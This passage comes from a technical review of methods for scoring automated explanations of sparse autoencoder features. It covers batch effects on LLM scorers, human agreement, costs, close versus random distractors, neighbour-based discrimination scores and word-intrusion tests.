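However, the scorer judges each passage with the other four, and its earlier answers, in context. A weakly activating passage may look like a poor match beside four strong ones and a good match beside four random ones. The scorer may also answer as if every prompt contained both activating passages and distractors. About one prompt in 17, or two or three of the 40 for each feature, will by chance contain only one kind. The fuzzing prompt includes a warning about this possibility, but the detection prompt does not.

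Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured in other tasks how much a model's judgement of an item depends on the rest of the batch. They asked five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters to judge 2,000 items per task in batches of 25, then reshuffled the items into new batches. When the task was to spot harmful comments or grade short answers, reshuffling changed 11–22% of the decisions, at least 6.5 percentage points more than only renaming the items' labels or rewording the instructions did. Both the texts of the neighbouring items and the model's earlier answers contributed to the changes. On an easy task, deciding from a review whether its star rating was high, only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changed.

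Judging items in batches barely changed the overall quality of the judgements, with an AUC within about 0.03 of the AUC for items judged alone. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) likewise found that six of eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on 3,962 tweets when the batch grew from one tweet to 100. Individual decisions can change while overall quality stays about the same, because the changes can cancel out in an average.

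Nobody has shown the same effect for feature explanations in batches of five, and it may well be smaller there because the batches are shorter and Llama 70B is larger than any model Xie and Alanwar tested. In their follow-up with models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6–15% of decisions changed. If the effect exists for feature explanations, it should mostly appear on ambiguous items, such as weakly activating passages.

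Dependence of this kind would make a single feature's score less precise than the formula for independent answers suggests. Suppose that whether one answer is correct has a correlation of $\rho$ with whether another answer in the same prompt is correct. With $k$ items per prompt, the variance of the accuracy grows by a factor of

$$1+(k-1)\rho$$

For five items and $\rho=0.2$, the factor is 1.8. A scorer that gets 75% of 200 items right would then have a standard error of 0.041 instead of 0.031. The increase is smaller if sharing a prompt mainly makes the scorer more likely to say "yes" to every item in it, because the extra hits and extra false alarms partly cancel. Neither case should have much effect on a median over 500 features.

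### Agreement with people and with simulation

Paulo and colleagues also asked people how well explanations fitted the text. For each passage, a rater chose one of four grades, ranging from an explanation unrelated to the text to one that describes the activation of the tokens. The researchers collected grades for 700 passages and 81 explanations, with at least five passages per explanation, and averaged the grades for each explanation. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these averages, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. A method that takes less compute, comparing vectors of the explanation and the passage, had a correlation of only 0.32.

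With 81 explanations, the order of the top three is uncertain. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly 0.55 to 0.79 for fuzzing and 0.42 to 0.72 for detection. The correlations still show that the tests that take less compute agree with people about as well as simulation does.

They are less informative about the choice of distractors. The top grade refers to the activation of the tokens, which makes sense only for passages that activate the feature. If the raters saw only such passages, they could judge whether an explanation fits them, but not whether it also fits passages that don't activate the feature. An explanation that is far too broad could then get both a high rating from them and a high score with random distractors.

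It also matters whether a model applies an explanation as a person would. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way of training autoencoders, had three people repeat the predictions of its model judge, GPT-5-mini, on 30 features. Their predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting feature scores was only 0.74. With 15 predictions per feature, a single different answer changes a feature's accuracy by almost 0.07, which can easily reorder features with similar scores. The model therefore seems an adequate substitute for a person on most individual items, but less so for ranking features on a short test.

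Agreement with simulation is harder to interpret because it depends partly on the simulating model. Fuzzing agrees with simulation better than detection does, but on a subset of 100 features, replacing Llama 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the simulator raised both correlations, from 0.69 to 0.75 for fuzzing and from 0.31 to 0.38 for detection. EleutherAI treats simulation as an older measure that a new one should roughly agree with, not as the correct answer.

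### What the savings buy

Detection costs about a sixth as much as the cheapest form of simulation when Llama 70B does both. That form of simulation requires the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in its prompt, which providers of leading closed models did not offer. Users of those models would have to request activations one token at a time. Paulo and colleagues estimate that doing this for 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $219,100, compared with $5,500 for detection.

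They argue that the fairest comparison is between detection with Llama and simulation with Claude, because the two models give similar detection and fuzzing scores but Claude is better at simulation. On that comparison, detection costs $588 and simulation costs $219,100, although the two tests don't measure quite the same thing. All these figures assume 100 passages per feature, so the full protocol with 200 would cost about twice as much.

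At these prices, a research group can test explanations as a routine part of other work. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders that each serve several layers of a model, and tested whether their features were as interpretable as those of autoencoders trained on one layer. They scored 64 random features from each autoencoder with detection and fuzzing, using Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer, and found the two kinds about equally interpretable. For a comparison like this, a rough score on many features is more useful than an exact score on a few.

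### Strong and weak activations

Random distractors require few resources, so it is also practical to test an explanation on both weakly and strongly activating passages. Sampling the same number of passages from each tenth of the activation distribution gives the weaker half of the activations as much weight as the stronger half. This can reverse the ranking of two explanations, as the following invented numbers show.

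| | Narrow explanation | Broad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, strongest tenth | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Hit rate, average of all tenths | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| False-alarm rate, random text | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy, strongest tenth only | 0.965 | 0.90 |
| Balanced accuracy, all tenths | 0.815 | 0.85 |

The narrow explanation scores higher on the strongest passages, but the broad one does better when passages of all activation strengths are included. The "buffer" feature described earlier is a real example. Its narrow explanation, written from the strongest passages, scored 0.80 in fuzzing, and its broad one scored 0.95. The narrow explanation scored 0.74 in detection, so if the scorer made hardly any false alarms, it must have missed about half of the activating passages.

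For the food feature described earlier, by contrast, the broader sample produced the vague explanation about prepositions and articles. Nearly every English passage contains such words, so the explanation fits random text as well as it fits the activating passages, and random distractors were enough to reveal the flaw.

Across many features, the choice of passages for the explainer matters less than these two cases suggest. The median fuzzing score was 0.77 when the explainer saw passages from every tenth, 0.76 when it saw a random sample of activating passages, and 0.73 when it saw only the strongest. With the method based on vector similarity, the strongest passages gave the best median, 0.70, compared with 0.68 for passages from every tenth and 0.66 for the random sample. Part of the advantage of broader sampling in fuzzing and detection comes from the test setup, because the explainer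 then sees the same range of activation strengths as the scorer. EleutherAI notes that matching the two distributions should raise scores.

The number of passages has a similarly modest effect. Raising it from 10 to 40 lifted the median detection score from 0.71 to 0.74, and raising it to 60 gave no further gain.

### An agent, a pipeline and human experts

If a higher score means a better explanation, careful investigation of a feature should raise the score. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of explanations for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. The first was delphi, EleutherAI's open-source software for the pipeline described above. The second was an agent, a language model that could form hypotheses about a feature, write sentences to test them, amplify the feature to see how Gemma's output changed, and revise its explanation after seeing the score. The third was a group of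 human interpretability researchers with similar tools. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated explanations and scored the explanations from all three sources.

| Source of explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

The agent and delphi each had the best explanation for 13 features, and the experts had the best one for a single feature. With so few features, the small gap between the agent and delphi means little, but both are far ahead of the experts.

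Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in the experts' explanations confused the scorer. The experts had tried to write short explanations that covered weak activations and edge cases, stated clear limits and mentioned effects on the model's output. They are unlikely to have understood the features less well than the others. Their vector-similarity scores were almost as high, which suggests that their explanations were at least about the right kind of text.

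One feature supports this reading particularly well. Delphi's explanation was just "The phrase 'so far'", and it scored 97.5% in detection. The human explanation also mentioned "so far", but added "thus far" and "to date" and said which word in each phrase was active. It scored 59%. Every passage that fits delphi's explanation also fits the human one. "Thus far" and "to date" could cause false alarms, but they are too rare in random text to cause many. A scorer that applied both explanations correctly would therefore have given them nearly the same score.

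For another feature, the experts wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. That explanation scored 55%, while delphi's description of the preceding text scored 85.5%. The scorer may have worked correctly, since the test covers only the passage and the explanation is about what comes after it. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are better described by their effect on the output. Detection doesn't reward explainers for discovering this, and the agent rarely used the tool that could have shown it.

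In some cases the experts may have been wrong, or their wording may have been too loose. An explanation about grammatical words in nonstandard uses scored 30.5% in detection. If that is a balanced accuracy, the scorer accepted distractors 39 percentage points more often than activating passages. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the explanation held up in manual tests, but a description that fits random text better than it fits the feature's own passages is of little use to a reader who sees only the text.

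They conclude more broadly that the scores may have a ceiling set by the features, many of which have no clean description in one sentence. They call the low human scores weak evidence for this. Some features do seem harder than others. The best of the three explanations averaged 91.6% for features whose activity was mostly on one token, and 76.7% for those whose activity was spread over many. But a ceiling would explain only why the agent could not beat delphi, not why the experts scored more than 20 points below both. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation also beat both automated methods, so neither had reached the limit, unless the script merely benefited from lucky test items.

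The comparison shows the effect of optimising the score more clearly. In one run, the agent tested four theories and then made 45 attempts at rephrasing its explanation to gain two percentage points. Over successive versions, its explanations came to resemble delphi's. The agent arrived at this similar style at a much higher cost, $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or $39,000 to $170,000 for 100,000 features. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining that many features with their pipeline at about $20.

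An explanation can also score well and still have serious faults. Parkhamchuk and Payne read delphi's explanations for 50 features and judged that 19 failed at least one of their criteria. Seven missed part of the feature's pattern or had the wrong scope, seven overlooked an effect on the output, two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long. One of the factually wrong explanations described "short substrings" when the feature responded to tokens ending in "u".

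Agents may do better under a different test. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that an agent improved on one-shot explanations for Gemma 2 models. That system tested competing hypotheses on prompts written for the purpose and judged them by several metrics, so precise limits in an explanation had more chance to improve its scores.

### Words that random text rarely contains

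The designers of the random-distractor test concede that it cannot show whether a feature that responds to an uncommon word does so everywhere or only in a particular context. EleutherAI calls random counterexamples "a weak signal for precision", and Paulo and colleagues explain that this is because a feature's typical token is unlikely to occur in random passages.

For the feature that responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the test can barely distinguish the correct explanation from the broader "the word 'stop'". Suppose "stop" makes up one token in 10,000. A hundred distractors of 32 tokens each contain 3,200 tokens, so "stop" appears 0.32 times on average, and 73% of such test sets don't include it at all. In those sets, both explanations get the same detection score. If "stop" appears once in the wrong context, the false alarm lowers the broader explanation's balanced accuracy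 by only 0.005.

For a common word, random distractors work much better. If "is" makes up one token in 100, about 27 of the 100 distractors will contain it, and an explanation that ignores the context will produce many false alarms. This may partly explain why the vague explanation for the feature on "is" scored only 0.43 in detection. The weakness of random distractors therefore mainly affects features tied to rare words or narrow subjects, and Paulo and colleagues expect such features to become more common as dictionaries grow.

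A test that works in the opposite direction, from explanation to text, suggests that many explanations leave out something important. EleutherAI gave a model 300 explanations of GPT-2 features, asked it to write ten passages for each that should activate the feature, and checked whether they did. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the passages activated the feature. The model may have written poor passages, but the explanations may also have omitted context that the feature requires.

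The 2024 post and the 2025 paper both suggest taking counterexamples from features with similar decoder vectors. *Automated Interpretability*, EleutherAI's documentation for delphi, describes another option, which is to search for non-activating passages similar in meaning to the activating ones. This option is off by default.

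## The case for close distractors

A close distractor is a non-activating passage that resembles the passages on which a feature is active. For example, a feature might be active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but have the explanation "the word 'stop'". If the scorer accepts 95% of the activating passages and 1% of random text, balanced accuracy is 0.97. If the distractors are instead passages in which "stop" follows some other word, as in "bus stop" or "please stop", the explanation fits them as well as it fits the activating passages. The scorer would then accept 95% of them too, and balanced accuracy would drop to 0.5. With equal numbers of random and close distractors, the false-alarm rate would be 0.48 and balanced accuracy 0.735.

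For any other mix, let $m$ be the share of distractors that are close, and let $f_r$ and $f_c$ be the false-alarm rates on random and close distractors. The overall false-alarm rate is the weighted average of the two, so

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{h+1-(1-m)f_r-m f_c}{2}=(1-m)B_r+mB_c$$

where $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the scores with only random and only close distractors. The mixed score lies on a straight line between them, provided that the scorer's answers to the activating passages don't depend on which distractors share the prompt. In the example, every ten percentage points of close distractors cost 0.047. AUC follows the same rule, because it also averages over distractors.

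The slope of the line differs between explanations, so the mix can change which one scores highest. The next table compares three explanations of the "stop" feature, again with invented rates.

| Explanation | Hit rate | False alarms, random text | False alarms, other uses of "stop" | Score, random | Score, even mix | Score, close only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.795 | 0.785 | 0.775 |
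| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| the word "stop" | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.735 | 0.50 |

With random distractors, the scoring cannot distinguish the correct explanation from the one that is too broad, and the broad explanation scores far higher than the narrow one. The narrow explanation scores higher than the broad one once more than 39% of the distractors are close.

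### Why random distractors favour broad explanations

Broadening an explanation raises the hit rate if the new wording covers activating passages that the old one missed. It raises the false-alarm rate on random text only by the share of ordinary text that newly fits. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, it appears in about 0.3% of 32-token passages. Broadening the explanation from "stop" after "don't" to every "stop" therefore raises the hit rate by 35 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by about 0.3 points.

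Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Semantic Regexes* from the design of the tests. With random distractors, a slightly broad description scores well, while one that is too narrow loses points. The reverse test, in which a model writes new texts from the description, penalises descriptions that are too broad, because many of the resulting texts don't activate the feature.

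Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, call the result of this reverse test clarity, and report it alongside three other measures.

| Measure | Comparison | Reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | activations on texts that a model writes from the description, against random texts | the described texts don't activate the feature |
| Responsiveness | activations on natural texts that fit the description, against natural texts that don't | fitting texts activate the feature no more than others |
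| Purity | average precision on the same natural texts | strong activations on texts outside the description |
| Faithfulness | how often the model's output fits the description when the feature is amplified, against when it is switched off | amplifying the feature doesn't produce the described text |

For responsiveness and purity, a model rates each natural text as clearly fitting, partly fitting or not fitting the description, and the calculation leaves out the partial cases. Faithfulness is the largest increase in fitting output at any amplification strength, divided by the largest possible increase.

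One of their features is active on the expression "under someone's belt" but has the description "belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high, but its clarity is low, presumably because a model asked to write about belts writes mostly about clothing. Purity behaves much like the hit rate here. It depends on whether strongly activating texts fit the description, and every text with the expression contains the word "belt". Responsiveness could reveal the problem if the sample included many texts about leather belts, but these are rare in natural text. Clarity detects the problem because the model writes the near misses from the description.

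The scores that Boggust and colleagues measured fit this account. They tested 100 features per layer in each of three dictionaries, using GPT-4o-mini as both explainer and scorer. Clarity is the AUC rescaled to run from 0 at chance to 1, the same scale as Youden's $J$. Random text almost never activates a sparse feature, so clarity is roughly the share of newly written texts that activate it. The table gives average scores for free-text explanations in the style of Paulo and colleagues.

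| Dictionary | Detection | Detection as $J$ | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 25,000 features per layer | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 features per layer | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 features per layer | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

From the smaller Gemma dictionary to the larger, clarity falls by 0.14 and detection by only 0.01. Features in the larger dictionary are probably more specific, so an explanation with the usual amount of detail leaves out more of the conditions they require, which detection with random distractors barely picks up. Clarity could also fall because the features are inactive on text that a correct explanation would cover.

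Boggust and colleagues also asked 24 AI experts to write near misses by hand for 12 GPT-2 features whose descriptions had all scored above 0.75 in detection. For each description, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one that almost fitted but should not. One feature was active on variants of "expected to", and its free-text description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation of future events. One participant therefore offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss, but the feature was strongly active on it. A structured description of the same feature, in effect "a form of 'expect' followed by 'to'", left out the remark about anticipation. On 9 of the 12 features, participants separated activating phrases from near misses at least as well with structured descriptions as with free text, although free text had higher average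 detection scores.

A single score can hide faults other than breadth. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer whose training had favoured high simulation scores. Many neurons with high simulation scores had low purity, meaning they were strongly active on text that their descriptions did not cover. The top tenth of neurons by simulation score did slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, but worse on purity.

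### Features that are inactive on look-alike text

Some near misses exist because the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that activate it. They show 15 activating passages to GPT-4.1-mini, without an explanation of the feature, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. They measure sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activate the feature.

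They applied this to a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed their filters, which removed rare features and those that stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Among the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on SAEBench's interpretability test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance cannot explain this many low scores. If all 1,347 features had a true sensitivity of 0.9, only about two would measure 0.5 or less.

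People confirmed that the new texts were good imitations. In a blind comparison, they judged 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its activating passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They judged only one of the 62 to be unrelated.

Texts like these are the closest possible distractors. If a feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 is inactive on 80% of the texts that look just like its own, no explanation can help a scorer reject them. A test that used only such texts as distractors would give a score of about 0.5. A low score on close distractors can therefore reflect a fault in the feature rather than in the explanation. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity declines as dictionaries grow, which may explain some of the fall in clarity between the two Gemma dictionaries.

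The explanations are still part of the problem. When Tian and colleagues added automated explanations to the prompt in preliminary experiments, the new texts activated the features less often. They attribute this to explanations that are sometimes too general and imprecise. Extra information should not have made the imitations worse unless it was misleading.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. A general feature such as "mathematics" is inactive where a more specific one such as "algebra" is active, because training rewards the autoencoder for using few features at once. "Mathematics other than algebra" would be a correct explanation of the general feature, but an explainer that is given only activating passages, as in the standard pipeline, is unlikely to find the exception.

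### Searching for similar passages

One way to find close distractors is to search ordinary text for passages that resemble the activating ones. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select non-activating sentences this way and report that they are more effective at refuting explanations. They conclude that generated explanations tend to be too broad and often miss features with several meanings. To address this, they write explanations as separate components and refine them step by step.

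Similarity searches usually turn each passage into a vector and select the non-activating passages whose vectors are nearest to those of the activating ones. If "stop" makes up one token in 10,000, ten million tokens should contain about 1,000 uses of it. Even if a tenth of those follow "don't" or "won't", the other 900 are near misses, which is more than enough for a test.

Whether similarity search finds hard distractors depends on what the vectors represent. Vectors for whole sentences mostly capture the topic. The nearest neighbours of "don't stop the music" may be about songs but not contain the word "stop", so the explanation "the word 'stop'" would correctly exclude them. For a feature tied to a word, searching for that word would probably give harder distractors. Similarity search seems better suited to features defined by a topic, such as one that is active on leftovers but not on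 other food.

### Passages from neighbouring features

Larger dictionaries often split a feature into several narrower ones with similar decoder vectors. This gave EleutherAI another source of close distractors. For each feature, the group found the ten other features with the most similar decoder vectors and used their ten most strongly activating passages as distractors in detection.

Balanced accuracy fell from above 0.8 to about 0.5. The activating passages didn't change, so unless the scorer answered them differently, its false-alarm rate must have risen by at least 0.6. The score gradually recovered as EleutherAI took the distractors from more distant neighbours, which suggests that the distractors' similarity to the feature caused the drop, rather than a general difficulty with strongly activating passages.

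Paulo and colleagues cite two other projects in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish very similar features. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's work on features using open autoencoders for Llama 3.1, and also found it hard to tell thematically similar features apart. They point out that training places no limit on how similar two features may be. Two features can each make sense alone yet have no clear difference to explain.

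### Counterexamples written by a model

Searches can only find near misses that exist in the sample. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write them instead. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* It tests other researchers' claim that groups of features represent reasoning because they are much more active on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text.

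For each combination of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens, such as "wait" or "let", into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became significantly more active, but some of these increases were small. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features had increases of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

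The features that didn't respond to inserted tokens went through a harder test, with at most 20 from each combination and 248 in total. Gemini 3 Pro received each feature's top tokens and some strongly activating passages, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote two kinds of text. The first contained the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a success if it activated the feature to at least half of its maximum on the original passages. The second paraphrased the original reasoning, and counted as a success if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. The process ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind.

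Ma and colleagues judged none of the 248 features to be genuine reasoning features, and were highly confident in rejecting 236. Many of the features activated on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or on the formal tone of textbook explanations. Their example of a misleading text is a complaint, beginning with "Okay", about a noisy coffee machine.

In a detection test, these two kinds of text would cause different errors. Given the explanation "reasoning", the scorer would reject the coffee-machine complaint, which does activate the feature, and so lower the hit rate. It would accept the paraphrased reasoning, which leaves the feature nearly inactive, and so raise the false-alarm rate. Only the paraphrases are close distractors, and not all of them would qualify, because detection counts any activation above zero as active. A paraphrase at 3% of the maximum would therefore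 be an activating passage.

The results are strong evidence against the claim that these features track reasoning regardless of how it is worded. But a search that continues until it finds exceptions doesn't measure how common they are. An explanation that fails on 1% of near misses could be refuted as thoroughly as one that fails on 90%, if the model is good enough at finding those failures. Running the same procedure on features with a known function would show how often it rejects a correct explanation.

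### Features that share a label

Another argument for close distractors concerns the explanations themselves. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counts how often experts gave different features the same label. It uses data from an earlier project in which researchers labelled features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M by hand. The count covers 722 features, although the stated figures for the two models, minus one duplicate, add up to 746.

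The 722 features have only 235 different labels. One of them, "plural nouns", covers 101 features, and 82% of features share their label with at least one other. Each label covers 3.07 features on average, but the label of a randomly chosen feature covers more than 20 on average, because most features belong to large groups with the same label.

McCann also expresses the overlap in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 = 9.50$ bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, which leaves 2.85 bits, equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

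Some of this overlap matters little for a test of explanations. The 101 "plural nouns" features are spread over 18 places in the two models, each with its own dictionary, an average of fewer than six per dictionary. Someone who knows which dictionary a feature comes from has far fewer candidates to confuse it with. McCann also notes that the corpus includes many Gemma features from the same conceptual area, and the most common labels are nearly all about grammar. The share of overlapping labels in a random sample could be quite different.

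The experts often knew that their labels were incomplete. Their notes on the "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing and particular positions in the sentence. Of the 70 features in the corpus with notes, 39 have qualifications such as "mostly" or "except" in them. The labels for at least some of these features omitted a better explanation that was available.

McCann expects machine-written explanations to overlap even more, but did not measure this. His definition of overlap requires identical wording, and by that definition they would probably overlap much less. Boggust and colleagues generated five explanations for the same feature from different samples of its passages. The wording was never identical when they used the free-text method in the table above, and was identical 33.6% of the time when they used their structured language. Free-text explanations can easily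 mean the same thing in different words, so counting exact matches would miss most of the overlap.

### Scoring a feature against its neighbours

McCann proposes a discrimination score that tests explanations directly against similar features. For a feature $f$, it selects the $k$ features that are most often active on the same texts. For each such neighbour $g$, it draws pairs of texts: one, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$. The scorer reads the explanation of $f$ and gives each text a rating $R$, the probability that it activates the feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the right text gets the higher rating, averaged over the neighbours:

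$$S=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g}\Pr\left[R(t^+)>R(t^-)\right]$$

If the distractor is "please stop", a text that activates a neighbour of the "stop" feature, then the explanation "the word 'stop'" gives the scorer no reason to prefer either text. The correct explanation should still let the scorer choose correctly nearly every time.

McCann suggests using eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this takes about 32 times as much computation as a detection score. That seems too high, because the 32 pairs require 64 ratings, whereas the standard detection test uses 200 passages. The small number of pairs is a bigger concern. If the pairs are independent, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of 0.09, so the score would be more useful as an average over many features than for a single one.

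McCann has not run the test, so there is no evidence yet of how real explanations would do. The supporting argument also has weaknesses. It includes a proof that detection scores cannot reveal shared labels, because two features with the same explanation that are active on exactly the same test passages get the same score. The proof is correct, but the discrimination score would not work for such features either, because no text activates one without the other and so there are no pairs to draw.

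A stronger argument doesn't assume identical activations. Suppose one feature is active on "don't stop" and another on "please stop", and both have the explanation "the word 'stop'". They may never be active on the same passage. Each would still score about 0.97 against random distractors, because random text rarely contains "stop". The choice of distractors causes this problem, and close distractors would solve it within ordinary detection.

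Even random distractors might be enough to show that the label "plural nouns" is too broad for a feature that is active only on plural nouns in algebra. Most 32-token passages contain a plural noun, so a scorer that applies the label literally will accept nearly all random passages, and the score will be close to 0.5. Random distractors fail to expose shared labels mainly when those labels describe rare words.

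The formula for the discrimination score also counts ties as failures, because it requires the right text to have a strictly higher rating. A label that fits both features equally well therefore scores about 0.5, as McCann expects, only if ties are rare. If a share $t$ of pairs are tied and chance decides the rest, the expected score is $(1-t)/2$. A scorer that gives "yes" at random with probability $p$, and "no" otherwise, gets $p(1-p)$, which is never above 0.25. One that accepts every text because the label always fits gets zero. Counting ties as half restores a chance level of 0.5 and turns the score into an ordinary AUC for each neighbour.

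McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. If 101 features were labelled "plural nouns", one with a detection score of 0.95 would get $0.95/101$, or about 0.009. A meaningless label that no other feature has would keep its full detection score of 0.5. The division ranks a true description far below a useless one, and a slight change of wording is enough to avoid the penalty. Dividing $J$ instead would give the useless label zero, but the penalty would still depend on a label's exact wording rather than its meaning.

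### When a distractor activates the feature after all

Similar features are often active on the same passages. EleutherAI took distractors from neighbouring features without removing the passages on which the original feature was also active. On those passages, "yes" is the right answer, but the test counts it as a false alarm. EleutherAI acknowledges that the low scores were therefore not entirely due to the scorer's mistakes.

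Suppose a share $q$ of the distractors are mislabelled in this way. A scorer with a perfect explanation accepts all the mislabelled distractors and makes no other errors, so its hit rate is 1, its measured false-alarm rate is $q$, and its balanced accuracy is $1-q/2$. If a fifth of the distractors are mislabelled, the best possible score is 0.9.

For an imperfect explanation, assume that the scorer accepts mislabelled distractors as often as other activating passages. The measured false-alarm rate is then $(1-q)f+qh$, where $f$ is the rate on the correctly labelled distractors. Subtracting this from the hit rate gives

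$$J_{\text{measured}}=(1-q)(h-f)=(1-q)J$$

Mislabelling therefore shrinks the distance from chance by the factor $1-q$. It could explain EleutherAI's whole drop, from a $J$ above 0.6 to about 0, only if nearly every distractor activated the original feature. A mixture of causes is more plausible. For example, if the explanations would score 0.6 against correctly labelled neighbours, but half of the distractors were mislabelled, the measured score would be 0.55, which is easy to mistake for chance. EleutherAI's result is good evidence that the explanations are much worse at separating neighbours than at rejecting random text, but it doesn't show that they are useless for separating neighbours.

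The remedy is to check every candidate passage and drop those on which the original feature is active. McCann's pairs meet this condition because $f$ must be inactive on $t^-$. But filtering cannot help with features of low sensitivity, which stay inactive on some texts that look just like activating ones. These texts are correctly labelled, yet they lower the score in the same way as mislabelled ones.

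### Describing a feature and identifying it

Some explanations don't need to be specific enough to pass a test with close distractors. "Plural nouns" can be a true and useful description of many features. A model may represent the same concept in several layers, and McCann accepts that shared labels are informative about the model in that case. If a researcher only needs to know roughly where to look, an explanation is adequate even if it also fits a neighbouring feature.

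Other uses depend on the difference between similar features. If researchers report that a model uses its "plural nouns" feature for some task, readers need to know which of several such features they mean, or at least whether it matters which one. Anyone who relies on a feature to detect harmful requests needs to know whether it is also active on harmless requests with the same vocabulary, and whether it misses harmful requests that are worded differently.

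A score on close distractors is also harder to interpret than one on random text, because it depends on how close the distractors are. EleutherAI's score moved from about 0.5 towards its usual level as the neighbours became more distant, and no distance is obviously the right one. McCann concedes that different ways of choosing neighbours will give different scores, and only conjectures that these methods would rank explanations in a similar order.

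The difficulty largely disappears if the close distractors are a random sample from a class of known frequency, such as all passages that contain "stop" but don't activate the feature. If $m$ is set to the real share of such passages, the weighted average of false-alarm rates used in the mixed score estimates how often the explanation wrongly fits ordinary text. If "stop" appears in 0.3% of passages and only a tenth of those activate the feature, at most 10% of the passages that fit "the word 'stop'" activate it, even though the explanation scores 0.97 on random distractors. A hundred passages with "stop" are enough to show this, but a random sample would need tens of thousands of passages to include that many.

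## The case for odd-one-out tests without an explanation

A low detection score can come from a bad explanation, from a scorer that misapplies a good one, or from a feature with no pattern to describe. The score alone doesn't show which. Paulo and Belrose therefore propose testing the feature before anyone explains it. They count a feature as interpretable if a person who has seen some of its activating passages can tell other activating passages from non-activating ones.

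Paulo and Belrose point out that to produce an explanation, researchers must decide which passages to show the explainer and how many, how to mark the active tokens, whether the explainer reasons before it answers, and how long the explanation should be. Each choice can change the score, although the feature stays the same. Paulo and Belrose also question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits into a few words. People can recognise a friend's handwriting without being able to describe it, and some features might be similar.

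### Word intrusion in topic models

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether the themes that topic models find mean anything to people. Each theme, or topic, gives every word a probability. They took a topic's five most probable words, added an intruder word, and asked people to find it. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If the topic's words have nothing in common, people have to guess, and one guess in six is right.

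Chang and colleagues chose intruders that were improbable in the topic, because a probable word might really belong there. Each intruder also had to be probable in some other topic, because a rare word might stand out just for being rare.

Wrong answers could also reveal flaws in a topic. For example, when a topic consisted of "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", seven out of eight people picked "taxis" instead of the planted intruder.

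But a low score didn't always mean an incoherent topic. The correlated topic model, one of three kinds in the study, generally predicted unseen text best but scored worst when people took the test. Chang and colleagues suggest that its intruders may sometimes have come from closely related topics, making them hard to spot even in a coherent list. Researchers still use word intrusion, although *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) names the cost of human annotation as one of the main obstacles.

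### Choosing between two images

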